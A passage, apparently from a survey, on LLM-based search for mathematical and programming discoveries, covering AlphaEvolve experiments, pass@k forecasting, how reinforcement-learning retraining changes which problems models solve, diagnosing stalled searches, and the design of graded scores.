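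Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that transformers can solve more problems when allowed even slightly more chain-of-thought steps. For example, some yes-or-no problems are solvable in about n^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of n steps. Known simulations between transformers and Turing machines already implied a much coarser gap, between t steps and t⁹. Le and colleagues sharpened it by padding the inputs with meaningless symbols. If n steps were always enough to solve what n^1.01 steps can, padding would show that n^1.01 steps are enough to solve what n^1.02 steps can, and so on, until this contradicted the coarse gap.

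These results don't mean that a trained model will use its steps well. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the source of several of them, states explicitly that the proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

Real models can also read only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. A bounded window can hold only finitely many different texts, so a deterministic model with one is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, as Schuurmans (2023) observes in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. He then connected an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory and, without changing its weights, got it to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

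*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the code around Schuurmans' model did part of the computing. It shows that a Gemini model is computationally universal without such code if its output can continue without limit. With a single prompt, the model correctly applied each of the 2,027 rules of a system that simulates a universal Turing machine. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) concludes that a fixed transformer with finite precision can't simulate every Turing machine, but an agent that combines such transformers with a memory, simple tools and a loop can.

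Generate-and-verify systems have a loop and a store, and many let the model write and run programs. What they can produce therefore depends mostly on the number of steps required and the chance of getting them all right, and rarely on computability. If a model gets each step right 99.99% of the time and never corrects an error, its chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake is 37%. For a million steps, the chance is about 10⁻⁴⁴. A Python program can reliably do the same million steps in about a second, but the model first has to write a correct program, and no theorem about transformers gives the probability that it will.

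### What changed the odds for AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong LLM with a cheaper one on the problem about overlapping copies of a function. The strong model cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. In 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the strong one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were similar in length, the cheap model still cost 7 to 15 times less overall.

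The comparison depends on the cost of checking, because each call produces another program to evaluate. If the evaluator takes hours on expensive hardware, evaluating twice as many programs could easily cost more than the cheap model saves. The gap in the number of calls also tended to be larger on harder problems. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions, and the experiments don't show whether it would have with a much larger budget.

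Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also occasionally used cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker models add variety, even though their ideas are worse on average. For example, suppose a strong model has a 1% chance per try of solving some problems and almost no chance on others, and a weak model has a 1% chance on some of those others. If we move 100 of 1,000 tries to the weak model, the strong model still has a more than 99.9% chance of solving each problem it is suited to. For each problem that only the weak model is suited to, the chance of success rises from almost nothing to 63%.

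AlphaEvolve was tested with 2 to 20 parallel threads. With 20, it beat the previous record much sooner but made more LLM calls in total, so the faster search didn't save money.

Information in the prompt made a larger difference. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it, though they give no measurements. Their clearest example is the Nikodym experiment, in which AlphaEvolve found far better sets after the team told it that such sets were possible. For q = 101² = 10,201, the plane has about 104 million points. Ignoring constant factors, the sets found without the hint left out about 94,000 points, and the best sets found with it left out about a million. No Nikodym set in this plane can leave out more than q^(3/2) + 1 points, or about 1.03 million, so there was almost no room for further improvement.

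Mathematicians already knew that such sets existed when the team ran the experiment. The LLM may have seen the construction in training, and the hint may have made the LLM more likely to reproduce it. The hint may also have steered the LLM away from small variations on its first approach. The team can't separate these explanations, and it describes only one experiment with the hint and one without.

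For an open problem, nobody can be certain that such a hint is true. But a user could easily tell the system that a result slightly better than the current record is possible, and compare the outcome with runs that lack this claim. In another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper on a related construction. Within a few hundred iterations, it reproduced the construction and slightly improved it for small primes. Giving hints of this kind is a useful way to test whether the system can produce a construction once it has the main ideas.

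### Forecasting from solved problems

It makes sense to measure p on similar solved problems before spending a large budget on an open one. The solved problems should range from easy to very hard. Ideally, their solutions appeared after the model's training data ended, since otherwise p partly measures memory. The model, prompt, time limit and verifier should be the same as in the planned search, because p depends on all of them.

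Suppose the system makes n tries on a problem and c of them succeed. For any k up to n, the best estimate of the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. With 2 successes in 100 tries, the estimate for 10 tries is 19%. Averaging these estimates over all the problems gives a success curve up to n tries.

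Going beyond n requires a model of how p varies between problems. Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons not to extend the curve as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The points on the curve all come from the same tries, so they aren't independent, and some are much more precise than others. The slope at small k may also be wrong for large k. For example, suppose the true failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. The first term dominates up to ten tries. Extending that term alone to 10,000 tries gives a failure rate of 0.009%, but the true rate is 0.4%, about 45 times higher.

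Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, then calculate the average failure rate for any k. For large k, this rate falls in proportion to k⁻ᵃ. They also give more tries to the problems that look hardest, because an easy problem will almost certainly be solved within a large budget whether its p is 0.25 or 0.75. They tested their method on data with 10,000 tries per problem. In every case, its forecasts from much smaller samples were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods.

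### How far a forecast can be trusted

A forecast can be badly wrong even if it is based on thousands of problems. Suppose we try each problem once and half the tries succeed. Every problem might have a chance p = 0.5 of being solved on each try, in which case ten tries on each would solve 99.9% of them. Or half the problems might have p = 1 and the rest p = 0, in which case more tries would solve nothing new. Trying more problems once each would not distinguish these cases, but trying each problem a second time would.

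Singh and Singh (2026) prove the general version in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With n tries per problem, even an unlimited number of problems reveals only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. The failure rate after k tries depends on powers up to pᵏ. When k is larger than n, the data are therefore usually consistent with a range of failure rates, and a single forecast requires an added assumption such as the beta distribution.

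Singh and Singh calculated this range for four sets of results from Llama-3 models on mathematics and programming problems, and compared each range with the failure rate implied by 10,000 tries per problem. The ranges in the table assume an unlimited number of similar problems, so they leave out ordinary sampling error.

| Problems and model | Failure after 1,000 tries | Range allowed by 16 tries | Range allowed by 64 tries |
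|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

For the larger model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the upper end of the range from 16 tries per problem is 2,600 times the lower end, while 64 tries give a very narrow range. In practice, sampling error adds further uncertainty. When a deliberately cautious method that allows for this error was applied to simulated tests of this size with 16 tries per problem, it could establish little more than that this model's failure rate was below about 28%.

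The beta distribution did reasonably well in three of the four cases, where its forecasts from 64 tries were 4.5% to 29% above the top of the plausible range for the true failure rate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, which was at least 85 times too low. Almost all of the failure came from a single problem with p = 0.0013, while every other problem had p above 0.2. A smooth curve fitted to many easy problems can easily miss one like this, and a search for discoveries is often aimed at a single very hard problem.

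Problems with p between 1/k and 1/n are a warning sign, since n tries mostly miss them and k tries mostly solve them. But the share of failures in this band doesn't determine the uncertainty. Singh and Singh kept the share fixed in artificial examples, and the relative width of the range still varied by a factor of 28 for 16 tries. They recommend reporting the direct estimate up to n tries, the range the data allow beyond that, and any model-based forecast separately. It also helps to test the forecasting method first, for example by predicting the result of 1,000 tries from the first 50 on a few problems where 1,000 are feasible. If each try is a whole run that costs hundreds of dollars, n may be only five or ten, and a forecast for hundreds of runs will depend almost entirely on the assumed curve.

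The fitted curve can also help to decide whether to continue after a failed search. Suppose 10,000 tries on the open problem have failed, and its p comes from the same beta distribution as the solved problems. The chance that another k tries succeed is then approximately

1 − (10,000 / (10,000 + k))ᵃ.

The chance of success in another 90,000 tries is 50% if a = 0.3 and 21% if a = 0.1. With few very hard problems in the sample, the data may be compatible with both values, so a forecast should give the whole range. Even that range is probably too optimistic, because problems people have already solved tend to be easier than unsolved ones.

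## Retraining the generator on its accepted results

The forecasts in the previous section treat p, the chance that one try succeeds, as fixed for each problem. Retraining changes p because each round makes answers like the accepted ones more likely and other answers less likely. For a problem that is still unsolved, p can rise if the correct answer resembles the accepted ones, which shortens the search. Otherwise, p can fall until the search has almost no chance of finding the answer.

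### How one round changes the probabilities

The NOVA model of Avestimehr and colleagues includes a simple rule for this. After each round, every candidate x gets a retraining score s(x), for example 1 if it is in the store and 0 if it isn't. The next distribution Q is the one that maximises

η × (average of s under Q) − D(Q, Q_t) − λ × D(Q, B).

D(Q, Q_t) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(Q(x)/Q_t(x)) over candidates x drawn from Q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. B is a fixed base distribution, usually that of the original model. The number η sets how strongly the scores count, and λ sets the strength of the anchor, which is the generator's pull back toward B.

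Take the case without an anchor first, so λ = 0. Adding a little probability to x changes the total at the rate η s(x) − ln(Q(x)/Q_t(x)) − 1. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every x, because otherwise moving probability from one candidate to another would still help. So ln(Q(x)/Q_t(x)) equals η s(x) plus a constant, and

Q_{t+1}(x) = Q_t(x) × e^(η s(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels when we compare two candidates. If a stored answer outscores a missing one by Δ in every round, the missing answer's probability relative to the stored one shrinks by a factor of e^(−ηΔ) per round. With ηΔ = 0.1, it falls by almost 10% a round, and after 100 rounds by a factor of e^(−10), or one in 22,000.

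Suppose the stored answer starts with a probability of 1% and the missing one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Let η = 1, and let the stored answer score 1, the missing answer 0.9 because it is similar to the stored one, and everything else 0. At first both answers gain probability from everything else, and after 7 rounds the missing answer is 45 times as likely as at the start. By then the stored answer has 91% of the probability, and its further gains also reduce the missing answer's probability. After 46 rounds the missing answer is back to its starting probability, and after 100 its probability is 1 in 2.2 million.

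With ten draws per round, this loop has a 47% chance of ever finding the missing answer, nearly all of it in the first 50 rounds. A generator that is never retrained has a 9.5% chance of finding it in the first 100 rounds. But that chance reaches 47% after about 640 rounds, and the generator would find the answer eventually.

Avestimehr and colleagues prove the general version. If some accepted answer keeps a fixed advantage over a missing one in every round, the missing answer's chances of appearing in each round have a finite sum, and it may stay missing forever. The exploration barrier doesn't explain this failure, because the missing answer was in the generator's support from the start.

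### What the anchor guarantees

With λ above 0, the same reasoning gives

Q_{t+1}(x) = Q_t(x)^ρ × B(x)^(1−ρ) × e^(γ s(x)) / Z,

where ρ = 1/(1 + λ) and γ = η/(1 + λ). Each round keeps only a fraction ρ of the distortion that has built up so far, measured in logarithms relative to B, and then adds some more. The distortion therefore can't grow without limit. If the scores never differ by more than L and the generator starts at B, every candidate stays within a factor of e^(ηL/λ) of its base probability. With η = L = 1, this factor is 2.7 for λ = 1 and 22,000 for λ = 0.1.

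If the scores stay the same from round to round, the anchored loop settles at exactly the distribution that the unanchored loop reaches after 1/λ rounds. The table shows the resulting probabilities for the missing answer from the example and for an unrelated answer that starts with the same probability but scores 0.

| Anchor strength λ | Similar missing answer | Unrelated missing answer |
|---|---|---|
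| No retraining | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 10,200 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 3 × 10⁴⁵ |

A moderate anchor is best for finding the answer similar to the accepted ones, while any retraining makes the unrelated answer harder to find. The best anchor strength depends on how similar the missing answer is to the accepted ones, which nobody knows in advance.

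An anchor preserves the support but can't enlarge it. The update multiplies powers of Q_t(x) and B(x), so a candidate with zero probability under both still has zero probability afterwards. Drawing every tenth candidate from a broader source would add new candidates, as would random mutation or a human suggestion.

The anchor also fixes how the number of draws grows with the number of discoveries. If the base model's valid answers follow the 1/jᵅ pattern described earlier, an anchored loop still needs on the order of Dᵅ draws to make D discoveries. Retraining can change the number of draws by a constant factor, possibly a large one, but it can't change α. All of this assumes that training adjusts each candidate's probability separately. In a neural network, many answers depend on the same weights, so the guarantee may not hold.

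### The dispute over trained models

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model produce new solutions or only makes it produce familiar ones more often. Many of their experiments use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

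Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on six mathematics benchmarks. The base models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 tries. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images. In the team's own training runs, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

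Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what the trained model can do. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they measured this on only two problems, with 16 solutions each. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved, so the bound may have exceptions.

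Soon afterwards, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that longer training does extend a model's reach. Their recipe, ProRL (2025), holds the model close to a reference copy and periodically resets that copy. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's gains in reach were on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's authors, then tested ProRL again in *The Invisible Leash?*. They allowed up to 8,192 tries per mathematics question and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. The table gives their totals for ProRL's second version and five other trained models. A question counts as "gained" if only the trained model solved it, and "lost" if only the model it started from did.

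| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1B (256 tries) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

A model can solve a question with a tiny p in one set of tries and miss it in the next, so some gains and losses are due to chance. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains are far more uneven than that, but the 23 against 16 for Phi-4 could easily be chance.

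Individual tasks show the pattern more clearly. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL's first version solved 96% on the first try and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 tries. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first try and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 tries the base model had solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of tries tested, so at least some of its gains look real.

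### Solutions that the base model did not find

*RL Grokking Recipe* also gives the clearest case of a gain. The paper uses a family of puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS, none of which the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct could solve in 128 tries per puzzle. After training in stages on 742 such puzzles, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. Failing 128 times on one puzzle is consistent with a p of up to about 2%, but failing on the whole family makes a p that high very unlikely.

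Other evidence comes from tasks that combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first, trains models on these pairs, and tests them on chains of three. A 4B model trained this way averaged 69.4% accuracy on the chains over eight tries, compared with 40.3% after the usual training on separate problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These averages don't show whether the base model could have solved the same chains with more tries.

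In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than those in training and find expressions with a structure they hadn't trained on. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and they remained unreliable on those nested on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

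Models also often fail to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models almost always failed when a problem needed two skills together. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that called for a different kind of strategy.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested this under tighter control. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11, with the digits renamed for each problem. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They trained one version only to work forwards, one only to work backwards, and one on a random mix of both methods. On short problems with 2 to 5 steps, all three scored about 80%.

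The team then applied reinforcement learning with problems of 6 to 9 steps. The versions that knew one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The version that knew both reached at least 95% in all three repeats, mostly because it learned which method suited which problem. It also made fewer errors within each method. No new method appeared in any run, but the runs lasted at most 1,000 training steps, so they don't rule out one appearing with longer training.

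A generator that only gets better at steps it can already produce can still find solutions the base model would never find in practice. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem in one try, p, is 10⁻¹⁰, too low for any practical number of tries to succeed. If training on easier problems raises the accuracy per step to 90%, p rises to 35%. This could be called sharpening, since every step was already in the base model's support, but it lets a search solve the problem in a few tries.

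### Why the measurements disagree

Many benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model given many tries can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. A trained model gives less varied answers than its base model, so it guesses correctly less often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that trained models then outperform base models at every number of tries.

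Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions to the problems that the models solved least often. The base model found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of the 6 that the researchers could judge on AIME. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a solution has to pass many tests. So guessing probably explains only part of the base models' lead. Wu and colleagues' programming results are less clear, because their two 7B models gained 13 solutions and lost 19 across two sets of problems, a difference that could be chance.

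The number of tries also matters. Even 8,192 failures on a question show only that p is probably below 1 in 2,700, and a single failure shows very little. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right afterwards. With 64 random samples per problem, the model solved all 29 even before training.

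A test's sampling method can also rule out solutions that the model gives a very small probability. Yue and colleagues sampled each token only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so a solution that needed a rarer token at any point could not appear in their test.

### Gains and losses in the same training run

Total scores can hide gains that larger losses cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a model could not solve within 256 tries before training. A fair number became solvable during training, but even more of the previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Training only on problems with no success in eight tries raised the share solved within 256 tries above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training only on easier problems could lower it. A model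 with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of failing eight times in a row, so some of the problems it failed can still produce successes to learn from later.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes the same tradeoff. When a model learns to solve hard problems, it loses the ability to solve some easy ones. In ordinary training, the network's internal representations hardly change, and most of the improvement is on problems that were already easy.

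In theory, training on correct answers need not make any correct answer less likely. Wu and colleagues prove that an ideal update, which accounts for whether each possible answer is right, multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 50%, each correct answer becomes five times more likely, including those that nobody has seen yet. Real training reinforces only the correct answers that appear in the sample, which gives them the kind of advantage that leads to lock-in in NOVA. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) observed a narrowing of this kind on 50 training prompts, where the model's solutions converged on a few recurring structures.

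Retraining does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints on GSM8K. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. This supports their conclusion that the model already had the knowledge it needed, but only for the 94.5% of problems it could solve at the start. On harder mathematics benchmarks, Wu and colleagues' OLMo model of the same size lost more than it gained.

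The later studies support Yue and colleagues' observation that this training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and often loses some rare ones. They don't support the claim that the base model is a strict upper bound, at least for any practical number of tries. It is still an open question whether such training can create a new method or only select, combine and improve known ones. The models in the controlled experiments are smaller than those people would use for a serious search, and a larger model has more methods to select from.

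### Keeping other answers within reach

NOVA suggests keeping the generator close to the base model, but the experimental evidence for this is mixed. Yue and colleagues tried it by adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. First-try accuracy stayed about the same, but the share of problems solved within 128 tries fell substantially, the opposite of what NOVA would predict. One possible reason is that such training estimates the penalty from answers the model still produces, so answers that have nearly disappeared hardly affect it. ProRL also used a KL penalty and still lost solutions.

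An anchor, which keeps the model close to the base distribution, may work better when applied only to selected problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) used 3,000 prompts and repeated the training with three random seeds. The problems most at risk were those the base model solved only occasionally. The paper proposes anchoring the model on those problems and training normally on the rest. This conflicts with the advice to concentrate training on the hardest problems, so a team would have to test both on its own material.

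When training on unsolved problems, the model also learns nothing from a problem if every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, because all the answers get the same reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum to deal with this. Easier versions of the target problem, or single steps from it, can provide the first successes.

Another way to preserve the original distribution is to mix original data into each round of retraining. Avestimehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping real data alongside generated data reduced the decline that can occur when models are trained on their own output, though that work didn't measure discoveries. The arithmetic experiment gives more direct evidence that varied data matter, since only the model that had seen both methods could learn to choose between them.

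Training on worked solutions from outside the model can extend the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single dataset in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised training on solutions. On Minerva, the reinforced model had the better first-try accuracy, 40.8% against 36.0%. Within 256 tries, however, the supervised model solved 66.9% of the problems, the base model 63.2% and the reinforced model 55.2%. An open problem may have no worked solutions to train on.

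A reward for diversity has to measure variety in the results, because a model can vary its wording more while its answers become less varied. ProRL's average next-token entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's output to the base model's level, but the trained model still solved fewer problems when both had many tries. Sampling 32 answers per training problem instead of 8 helped only slightly. A reward for distinct verified solutions would suit a search better, but neither team tested one.

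The evidence for keeping separate generators is easier to interpret. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the base model solved 2,563 of 3,404 questions and ProRL v2 solved 2,436, but together they solved 2,611. The combined total took twice as many tries, although a search could instead split a fixed number of tries between the two models. Saving earlier checkpoints also helps. In another of the team's training runs, the share of olympiad problems solved within 256 tries fell from 88.0% before training to 86.7% after 30 steps and 79.7% after 300.

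A system may also get much of the benefit without retraining. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) draws answers from the base model in proportion to a power of their probability, which makes likely answers even more likely. With the fourth power, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On a single try, this method nearly matched GRPO on mathematics and sometimes beat it on tasks outside the training domain. Each answer takes more computation, but because the base model is unchanged, a search can return to ordinary sampling at any time.

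## Finding out why a search has stalled

A search may stop improving because retraining has narrowed the generator, but there are other possible causes. The prompts may keep leading the generator back to the same idea, good and bad attempts may get the same score, or the store may already hold the best possible answer. The best score stays flat in each case, but the remedies differ, and some are expensive.

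In *Don't gamble, GAMBLe*, Ellis and Castro (2026) propose a framework for telling these cases apart. They divide a system into a generator, an assessor (their name for the verifier and its score), a search mechanism, and a budget. The mechanism selects earlier candidates, builds prompts from them, and may change its strategy during the run.

### Two ceilings and five cases

The generator's ceiling is the highest score it could reach with any prompt at all. In symbols, it is the upper limit of all scores s for which

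P(score ≥ s, given prompt c) > 0 for at least one prompt c.

The system's ceiling is never higher than the generator's, because it counts only the prompts that the mechanism can build during a run. Suppose a generator can score as high as 90 when its prompt contains the right example, but the mechanism never finds that example, so the system can't get past 60. A better mechanism may be enough to reach a target of 80, but a target of 95 requires a different generator.

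Taken literally, this definition puts an LLM's ceiling close to the highest score any program can get, because an LLM's support contains almost every program. The ceilings are more useful if we count only the effective support. Nobody can observe the ceilings directly, so Ellis and Castro infer them by comparing set-ups. The table gives their five cases, with signs a user could look for.

| What limits the search | Sign | Remedy |
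|---|---|---|
| Generator | Different mechanisms all stop at about the same score, below the target | Change the generator |
| Search mechanism | The same generator gets further with another mechanism | Change the mechanism |
| Budget | Longer runs of the same set-up keep improving | Run more iterations |
| Assessor | Candidates of clearly different quality get the same score | Make the score or the feedback more detailed |
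| Nothing (saturated) | The score is close to the system's ceiling, and more runs hardly raise it | Stop, or change the set-up if the target is higher |

A single run is rarely enough to show why a search has stalled. Ellis and Castro prove that, under mild assumptions, the best score so far doesn't determine a run's chance of improving. For example, two runs may both have reached 60, one with a store full of near-copies and the other with several different ideas. Their next prompts will differ, and so will their chances of improving.

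### What 760 runs showed

Ellis and Castro tested the framework in more than 760 runs of at most 60 iterations each, using 12 generators, three mechanisms and three problems from a programming benchmark. The simplest mechanism, Best-of-N, repeatedly prompts the generator to improve the top-scoring program and shows it a few other good ones. AdaEvolve evolves several separate populations and reacts when they stagnate. EvoX also changes its own search strategy during the run.

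The first problem was to fit up to 10,000 polyominoes (shapes made of joined squares) into the smallest possible rectangle. Denser packings scored higher. With Best-of-N, Claude Opus 4.6, a leading commercial model at the time, had a median score of 21.5. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open-weight model that ranked lower in general capability, had a median score of 45.0.

But EvoX raised Claude's median by 46 points, well above the smaller model's, while AdaEvolve lowered it by 5. Claude's poor result with Best-of-N was therefore mostly due to the mechanism. GPT-OSS-20B ended near 44 with all three mechanisms, which suggests that the generator was the limit. This isn't conclusive, because some other generators also stayed near 44 until AdaEvolve raised their scores to around 70, and a fourth mechanism might do the same for GPT-OSS-20B.

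A more sophisticated mechanism can also make results worse. GPT-5.4 had a median score of 28.7 with Best-of-N, but with AdaEvolve it scored zero in 8 of 11 runs. On the second problem, choosing the most valuable load within limits on mass and volume, GPT-5.4 typically needed 2 iterations to reach the optimum with Best-of-N and 24 with AdaEvolve, but Claude Opus 4.6 needed 39 with Best-of-N and only 12 with AdaEvolve.

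The third problem was to find a short path through a grid that visits every open cell and whose list of moves reads the same forwards and backwards. All 286 runs scored zero. The generators had written over 120,000 candidate programs, typically about 220 lines long, and 93% of them used standard graph search methods. Many contained correct reasoning about the palindrome condition, but none met all the conditions. The scoring gave no partial credit, so even a path that missed only a tenth of the cells scored zero.

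Ellis and Castro conclude that the assessor limited this search. Their evidence shows that the score gave the search no guidance, but not that better guidance would have been enough. They acknowledge that they didn't test partial credit. They also list the same result as evidence of a capability threshold for generators, and both explanations may be true.

The 60-iteration limit matters when comparing mechanisms, because one that looks useless after 60 iterations might be the best after 6,000. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of LLM samples, and EvoX reconsidered its strategy only every 20 iterations, which gave it very few chances to benefit from doing so.

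Five of the 12 generators belong to eb1, a closed-source family that combines several models with internal checks. One of them had the best packing score, 82.3, but outsiders can't inspect how it works. One eb1 iteration may also involve many hidden model calls, so fewer iterations don't necessarily mean less computation. Ellis and Castro say they base their main findings on the seven publicly available models. They also caution that all three problems come from competitive programming and that their repeated runs could have missed rare successes.

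### Cliffs and graded scores

The palindrome score gives zero to every invalid path and to any valid path at least twice as long as the reference path. The search then can't keep partial progress, as in the earlier example of a target three changes away. A graded score, by contrast, changes as candidates get closer to meeting the conditions.

AlphaEvolve's touching-cylinders problem, where a score based on distances worked better than counting contacts, shows how to replace a cliff. The question is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their central lines are a distance of 2 apart. Georgiev and colleagues therefore minimised the sum of

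(2 − distance)²

over all pairs. Moving a pair from 2.1 to 2.01 apart reduces its term from 0.01 to 0.0001, so the search can detect small improvements.

With this score, AlphaEvolve reduced the sum for seven cylinders to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. That isn't a proof, but it is close enough to zero for mathematicians to start on a proof with known methods. An earlier team had already used months of computing time to prove that seven is possible.

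For eight cylinders, the sum never fell below 0.003, which is a typical error of about 0.01 per pair. Counting the unknowns suggests why. Placing each cylinder takes four numbers, but six of the total only move or rotate the whole arrangement. Seven cylinders therefore leave 22 numbers to satisfy 21 conditions, while eight leave 26 to satisfy 28. Eight is probably impossible, though this count doesn't prove it. The five cases don't cover this possibility well, because if no arrangement can reach the target, every generator counts as too weak by their definition, even though changing it won't help.

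A search guided by a graded score can also come very close to a target that doesn't exist. In another problem, AlphaEvolve placed points in the plane, no three on a line, and tried to minimise the number of convex hexagons they form. With 17 points, it got down to one hexagon. It could not have reached zero, because mathematicians have proved that 17 such points always form at least one.

Graded scores need to separate valid candidates from invalid ones. One problem asks for a large set A of numbers from 1 to N such that ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1 for all a and b in A. Georgiev and colleagues scored each set as its size divided by N, minus the number of pairs that break the rule. The size divided by N is never more than 1, and each bad pair subtracts 1, so only a valid set can have a positive score. An invalid set with two bad pairs still scores higher than one with two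 hundred.

A cliff in the score does less harm when valid candidates are easy to produce. When AlphaEvolve packed squares into a larger square, any overlap scored minus infinity, while a valid packing scored the sum of its side lengths. It still matched the best known packings for seven different numbers of squares between 10 and 50, though it fell short for some larger numbers. The generator could easily write a packing without overlaps, and among valid packings the score varied gradually.

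### Scores that point the wrong way

A score can give clear guidance and still lead away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse. The paper calls an objective deceptive when following it is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time.

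In the main experiment, an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT evolved the small neural network that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The usual score was how close the robot ended to the exit. The hard maze had dead ends near the exit, and the real route first led away from it, so robots that started along that route scored worse than those stuck in a dead end.

Lehman and Stanley replaced this score with one for novelty. They described each robot's behaviour by its final position and compared it with the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had been unusual. The novelty of robot x was

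(d₁ + d₂ + ... + dₖ) / k,

where d₁ to dₖ are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours. In the maze they used squared distances between final positions. A robot scored well if it ended up somewhere few others had been. The exit played no part in this score, and the program checked for it only to know when to stop.

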